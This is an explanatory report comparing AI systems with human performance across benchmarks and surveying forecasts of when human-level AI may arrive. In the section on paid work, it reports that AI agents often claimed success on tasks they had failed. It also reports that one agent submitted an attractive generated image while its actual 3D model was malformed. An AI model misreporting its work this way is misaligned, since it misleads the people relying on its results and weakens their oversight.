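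The headline figure is also the best of several. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 per cent. ARC Prize lists both figures, for Astra at two reasoning-effort settings. Either would be far above an ordinary player's score. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, presumably so low because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

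ARC Prize still says that a full score does not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. People have to use many of their skills without fixed rules, definite goals or predictable effects. For example, a counsellor may say the same sentence to the same client on two days and get a laugh the first time and silence the second.

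### Paid and realistic work

Several newer benchmarks use tasks from people's jobs. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. *GDPval* (2025) gives the main score as the win rate of the model's work against the professional's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6 per cent. In a later update, the best model won or tied about 74 per cent of the comparisons.

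That suggests parity with professionals only on tasks that someone else has already defined. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do a whole job. For example, an accountant who receives a clear brief and all the right files doesn't have to work out what is needed or track down documents, which are part of the job.

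Recent GDPval results are also harder to compare with people. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but the company left the benchmark out of its launch results for Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, on which Astra ranked well below its predecessor, according to Live Science. That version ranks models against one another, so even first place would not show that a model had beaten a professional.

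The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects from the freelance market, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent's automation rate was close to zero.

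*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI agents on office work that runs across several programs. Each task places an agent in a small simulated company and gives it one instruction. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a €120,000 deal as won and notify the right people. Three customers have nearly the same name, the spreadsheet holds both an old exchange rate and the current one, and the rules about whom to notify are in an email that the instruction doesn't mention. The agent passes only if every record and message is right at the end.

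*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. Each is a project that an expert had already completed in their own work, often over days or weeks. Software scores most results against the expert's own version or fixed criteria.

| Benchmark | Human comparison | Early best score | Latest best score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A paid professional's work on the same project | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Mazeika; Center for AI Safety |
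| AutomationBench | None | 9.9% (April 2026) | 56.3% (December 2026) | Shepard and Salimans; Zapier |
| Agents' Last Exam | The expert's own finished project | 24.0% of tasks fully passed (June 2026) | 59.3%, probably with partial credit (September 2026) | Sun and colleagues; OpenAI |

The two scores for Agents' Last Exam are probably not comparable. OpenAI lists another model, Claude Fable 5, at 48.7 per cent, but Sun and colleagues found that it fully passed only 22 per cent of the tasks. This suggests that OpenAI's figures are averages that include partial credit. In June, most agents fully passed none of the tasks in the hardest group.

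Partial credit makes a large difference to scores. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a more lenient version of AutomationBench, the best models meet 94 per cent of objectives. If a task has ten objectives and an agent has an independent 94 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will complete the whole task only about 54 per cent of the time (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). An employer who needs the whole task done would care more about the 54 per cent, because somebody has to find the mistakes in the other 46 per cent of attempts.

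AI agents often report success on tasks they have failed. In April, Claude Opus did so in 72 per cent of the AutomationBench tasks it failed, and Google's Gemini did so in 91 per cent. On an architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the file. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent on the index, compared with 6.3 per cent from human evaluators.

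A typical adult who attempted all 240 projects in the index would probably score well below 15.8 per cent, so these low scores don't mean that AI is worse than an ordinary person at this work. Each project went to a specialist in that kind of work, and few animators could also transcribe music and draw up a floor plan.

### Guessing, learning and physical work

AI models already have a superhuman breadth of knowledge, but many are poor at recognising its limits. Artificial Analysis tests both with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for Astra, both at maximum effort. By November, it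 was 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest rate, at 4 per cent in late October. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a rate of 59 per cent answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16, while a model with a rate of 4 per cent answers only one or two wrongly. No human expert knows enough to do well across all these subjects, but a solicitor asked about drug doses will normally decline to answer. A model that guesses on more than half the questions it can't answer correctly lacks this caution, though Argon's result suggests that the fault isn't inherent in LLMs.

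People also get better at a job by doing it. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis said AI still lacks continual learning and needs better memory and better long-term reasoning and planning. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests continual learning on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, where it can use what it learned earlier. The models stay fixed during the test, so an agent can learn only by saving notes, files and reusable procedures in its harness. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

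Those figures understate how often the systems pass the levels they reach, because one failure ends the task. If an agent had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached, it would complete all five 0.75⁵ ≈ 24 per cent of the time and pass about 46 per cent of all levels. Opus 5's results were close to this. Its overall scores don't show whether it learned along the way, because it may have learned nothing, or its learning may have offset the greater difficulty of later levels. The effect of feedback is better evidence about learning. Across the 17 systems, being told what was wrong and given a chance to correct it raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

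Developers partly make up for weak memory by improving the software around the model (the harness). OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes during long programming sessions and search through earlier parts of the work. Astra is still relying more on written records than on memory, but that may be enough for many jobs.

AI is more clearly behind people at physical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as the main exception. AGI Society's list of proposed AGI tests includes the "Wozniak Coffee Test", in which a robot must go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Most adults could do this easily. People who define AGI disagree about whether making coffee is a mental task, and so about whether an AI that fails this test falls short of human level.

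### Can one score sum up the profile?

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems out of 100, using a well-educated adult as the standard. They allow up to 10 points each for general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. In October 2025, they gave 27 points to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 57 to GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

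A total score can hide a gap like that. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on storing long-term memories, so both total 90. They would be very different as counsellors, because B would not remember a client or what they had discussed from one week to the next.

A geometric mean would expose the gap. Instead of adding the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, it multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

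(*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

System A still gets 9 out of 10, but B gets 0, and so would GPT-5. This rule goes too far in the other direction. A blind person who scored 0 on vision would also get 0 overall, and nobody thinks blind people lack human intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ. He couldn't have worked as a counsellor, but he plainly had a human mind. The right rule depends on whether the goal is to find out if a system is intelligent or if it can do a particular job.

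It also matters whether the claim is about one system or about AI as a whole. In April, Claude Opus and Gemini each solved just under 10 per cent of the AutomationBench tasks, but about 70 per cent of the tasks each one solved were tasks the other failed. Together they solved nearly 17 per cent, although some of the difference between them may have been luck. Someone who combines the best results from every developer, such as Astra's skill at games and Argon's caution about facts, is describing an AI much more capable than any that people can use.

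In people, one ability is usually a fair guide to others. An employer who hires a mathematician doesn't check whether she can find the right customer in a spreadsheet or remember what a colleague told her the day before. Current AI systems don't support such inferences. For example, a proof about fluid flow is no evidence that the same system would make a good counsellor. The Remote Labor Index found that AI systems' success did not fall as projects took professionals longer, although much forecasting relies on "time horizons", which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. Showing that AI is as good as a person therefore requires testing each ability separately.

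## When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Forecasts of human-level AI published in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Much of this range comes from forecasters predicting different events, so a date means little unless readers know exactly which event it refers to.

### Surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other specialists. It also puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose forecasts in scored tournaments have been unusually accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the evidence that superforecasters' skill lasts comes from several years of geopolitical forecasting. It is less clear how well that skill carries over to forecasting a technology's progress over decades.

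In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. In counselling, for example, it would have to do better than about nine in ten counsellors at nearly all their non-physical tasks.

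The median expert expected human-level AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 per cent likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' chances by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Their forecasts therefore imply an even chance by the late 2050s, several years after 2050.

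The right answer also depends on how long the panellists take to agree that a system meets the definition. If they take five years, the right answer is five years after the system appears. They answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, so they might well give earlier dates now.

An older survey shows how much a question's wording can matter. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69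 years later. Perhaps "every task" made people think of a long list of puzzles, and "every occupation" of surgeons and primary-school teachers. Neither date looks very reliable, and the one for tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

The AI Impacts survey and the superforecasters both arrive at 2047 only by coincidence, because the definitions differ. In the survey, machines must do "every task", including physical work, more cheaply than human workers. The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as the worker.

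In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a survey in which about 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the result as a forecast of slow progress. A researcher who expected somebody to find a better approach in 2027 could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI never to arrive.

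### Individual forecasts

According to the news site Digg, Shane Legg said on 25 November 2026 that the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 was over 50 per cent, and provisionally estimated it at 65 per cent. Minimal AGI only has to match a typical person at ordinary mental tasks. A typical person could not do an actuary's job well, so a system could meet this standard and still fall far short of the standard the institute set its panel.

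The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further, predicting that by 2030 AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejects the idea that a current system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs, and he has long argued that such models lack basic learning abilities. His forecast relies instead on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.

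Later in November, Patel hosted a discussion between the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they mainly disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at over 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

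Those dates make the two men look further apart than their probabilities do, and both said the difference in probability wasn't huge. A small change in probability can move a median by many years. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 52 per cent chance before 2029 and another gives it 45 per cent, and both think it will take until the 2040s if it hasn't happened by then. They nearly agree, but the first forecaster's median is before 2029 and the second's is in the 2040s.

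### Extending a trend

Some forecasters start from a measured trend instead of an overall judgement. The best-known trend is the growth in AI models' time horizons, which the non-profit METR measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how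 long the agent can work, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its list and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, Mythos had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

So far the horizon has grown exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals. If that continues, the time *t* until it reaches a target is

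*t* = *d* · log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

where *d* is the doubling time, *H*₀ is today's horizon and *H*\* is the target. The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two horizons. For example, going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, means growing by a factor of 125. Seven doublings give a factor of 128, so it takes about seven.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days (about six and a half months) over the whole period it covers, but 130.8 days (just over four months) since 2023. Seven doublings take 28 months if each takes four months, and 49 months if each takes seven. Counting from May 2026, an AI agent would complete half of all year-long tasks by September 2028 in the first case and by June 2030 in the second.

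The starting point matters too:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Time if *d* is 4 months | Time if *d* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |
| 0.16 hours (50% success, in a field where AI is a hundred times further behind) | 13.6 | 54 months | 95 months |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also self-contained, and software can score the results. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

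Even a correct date for the 2,000-hour horizon would not be a date for human-level AI. A working year is a convenient target, but nobody has shown that an agent that can complete half of all year-long programming projects could also do everything else people do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this criticism in 2025, when many people took METR's trend as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. The calculation also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which did not hold for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

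For well-specified software, though, 16 hours may be too low a starting point. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos, at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents have also written, imperfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months.

The recent pace may not last either. In early 2026 the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this partly to developers' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The share of their computing power that developers devote to it can go from small to large only once, so the paper forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

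### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The doubling time is fixed in the formula, but it would shrink if AI helped its developers work faster. Some evidence on this now comes from inside two of the leading laboratories.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI use and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

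The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump. The philosopher Toby Ord allows for that jump and finds that the same scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast. METR also got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its rivals, though its models may also have been less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs.

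Outsiders can't settle this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. Rodriguez notes that the hidden evidence made METR more confident in the doubling. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so its confidence should carry some weight, but readers can't check the evidence themselves.

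Doubling the pace of AI progress would require much more than doubling the amount of research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If total progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

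Finding better algorithms takes labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(*LC*). With *C* unchanged, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

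In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. Cotra's estimate also depends on the doubling being real. If the speed-up were 1.4, the same steps would give algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast and about three times as much labour (1.8² ≈ 3.2), before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

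By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI had written more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human input. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

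DeepMind tracks its progress with an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, about 30 per cent faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. But DeepMind and Anthropic may differ less than their conclusions suggest, because a few months of data could easily be too little to detect a modest speed-up, and 30 per cent is also the low end of the range that METR gave with its overall estimate for Anthropic.

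The company's leaders have been less cautious than its report. On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. Others use it only for AI that builds its successor without human involvement, which neither laboratory has reported.

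### Why the dates differ

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they predict different milestones. Minimal AGI could arrive in 2027, as Legg thinks likely, and the panel's AGI, which has to outdo most professionals at their own jobs, could still arrive in 2050. Erdil's 2040 is later than Patel's 2030 partly because full automation is a broader target than expertise in every field. If full automation includes physical work, it also requires building robots.

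Kokotajlo and Erdil, however, give different odds for the same event, so definitions can't fully explain the disagreement. Forecasters also disagree about what might slow AI research. If researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments to run, AI that did all their other work instantly would only double their speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubling counts against the strictest views of these limits, which would have ruled out such a large gain from extra labour alone. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the result.

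Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did, but he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Someone who agrees with him could expect automated AI researchers by 2028 and superintelligence much later. The date for automation is also uncertain. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model that predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

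Bottlenecks may slow progress more outside AI research, for example in counselling, where developers have to wait for clients' long-term results. Forecasts that cover every occupation should therefore give later dates than forecasts about software, unless AI finds a way to learn such jobs from much less feedback.

Forecasters also disagree about acceleration. If the first of the seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all seven take about 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant pace. If each takes 10 per cent longer, they take about 38. Small disagreements about the trend in *d* lead to larger differences in forecast dates the further ahead the target is.

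The institute's panel apparently expected a marked slowdown. Its median expert thought that AI would reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, about 1.4 doublings short of eight. If the horizon doubled every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but anyone who quotes their forecast of 2050 should know that they also expected software agents to improve much more slowly than they had been.

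Cotra describes the opposite possibility, in which faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. A naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. Several researchers moved towards this view after METR's report on Anthropic. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

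## How reliable are forecasts of human-level AI?

Confident forecasts of human-level AI are almost as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. All three predictions appear in the online list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*.

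Turing's forecast for 2000 was also too early, but it came true more than twenty years later. Simon's forecast about chess came true late too, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

These predictions are famous partly for how badly they failed, so they may not represent what most researchers thought. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether people should correct today's forecasts for past over-optimism. The size of any correction depends on whether it is based on Simon's predictions or on the responses to Michie's survey.

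### Do experts predict better than amateurs?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey. A survey of many researchers therefore counted the same as one journalist's guess. Experts in fields such as AI research and software made 62 of the dated predictions, and non-experts made the other 33.

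Armstrong and Sotala compared expert and non-expert predictions of human-level AI and found no detectable benefit from expertise. The experts often disagreed by fifty years. About 34 per cent of experts and 39 per cent of non-experts predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The predictions did not fit the law. Of the 55 for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

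The comparison with amateurs is weaker evidence against experts than it looks. It measures how far away people predicted human-level AI to be, not how accurate they were, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The same pattern would appear if journalists repeated what researchers told them, even if the researchers knew a great deal. A twenty-year forecast can also turn out to be right. In 2010 Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years, and Hassabis has since called that forecast "pretty much on track", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

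Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument, which is that the task itself is poorly suited to expert judgment. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do the next morning, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to learn the answer. People are also better at predicting "grind", work that needs only time and money, than at predicting insight. Nobody can say when someone will come up with a missing idea, especially without knowing what the idea is. Anyone who bases a forecast on faster computers therefore has to show that human-level AI needs no new ideas, and many of the forecasters in the database did not.

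### Predictions that came too late

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks and new technology in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to have known answers. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

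A logarithmic score measures how bad such a miss is. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what actually happened, the penalty is

penalty = −ln(*p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who was certain and right gets a penalty of 0, and the penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Here it is about 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. Someone who had flipped a coin, and so said 50 per cent, would have got 0.7.

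Under this score, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10 per cent chance has an expected penalty of 0.33 if they say 10 per cent, 0.47 if they say 1 per cent to sound decisive, and 0.69 if they say 50 per cent to play safe.

But one large penalty doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. Suppose someone gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of 43 unrelated events, and one of them happens, which is about what they should expect. Their total penalty is 3.77 + 42 × 0.023 ≈ 4.7, compared with about 30 for the coin-flipper.

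The other AI questions make the superforecasters' record look poor. LLMs also scored much higher than expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. Across these and the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6 per cent. Anyone who underestimated LLMs would probably get all four questions wrong, so these aren't independent failures. The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

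A result like the one at the Olympiad can also show which forecasters to trust more. The experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so anyone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts 3.7 times as much weight on similar questions. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* applies the same rule to a bet on the Olympiad between the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16 per cent chance of gold, about twice Christiano's figure. Success would about double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, but failure would raise Christiano's relative weight by a factor of only 1.1, because both had expected failure. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change the weights much.

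Later forecasts of AI progress had similar problems. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a benchmark of hard programming problems, and the median expert expected the best score to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast was less wrong than the five-year gap suggests. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them.

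People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's predictions, made about a year ahead, of the state of AI at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7. They were too optimistic about one programming benchmark and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

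### Hassabis's changing estimate

Forecasts can also change quickly. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years, and he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

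The estimate did not fall steadily. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, has him saying "three to five years" in January 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sets two of his 2026 answers side by side and agrees with the slower one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, expects no AGI this decade. Converting the answers into calendar years makes them easier to compare:

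| When Hassabis spoke | Estimate | Implied dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 | Marcus |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 | Tom's Guide |

His latest dates fall within the range he gave in January 2025. He moved away from that first estimate and then back to it, so the change looks dramatic only when December 2025 is compared with October 2026.

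Probability theory offers a test of whether revisions like these are sound. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. She thinks next year's models have a 40 per cent chance of being impressive, which would raise her estimate to 60 per cent. Otherwise, she would lower it to 10 per cent. Her average future estimate is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3

which is the same as her present one. If it were higher, she would already have reason to raise her estimate. A good forecaster therefore can't predict the direction of her own next revision, and someone who keeps moving the same way has probably been reacting too slowly. But a few moves in one direction may just reflect a run of surprising news.

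There was plenty of such news in 2026, so some movement was justified. In May, Hassabis cited the progress of AI agents and said coding agents were making engineers much more productive, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Faster research is a good reason to expect AGI sooner. But his list of missing abilities changed much less. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, planning and long-term memory, and in April 2026 he still listed memory and reasoning, along with continual learning.

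His answers are also hard to score because he rarely says how likely his ranges are. In a 2025 interview, though, he put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at perhaps 50 per cent, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. If he also gives "two to three years" an even chance, that leaves plenty of room for later dates, but if he means the range to cover nearly every possibility, it seems far too narrow for something that may depend on new ideas.

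The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has moved more slowly. It rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months, the experts who answered twice raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Small revisions don't necessarily mean better forecasts. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos was already close to that before the survey closed.

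### Where the errors come from

Some forecasting errors come from how the question is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains why he gave only 2 per cent for 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

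OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so the Clay institute could not recognise it before September 2028. Mayland's 2 per cent forecast will therefore probably score very well, although AI solved the problem more than a year before his deadline. Anyone who read the figure as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

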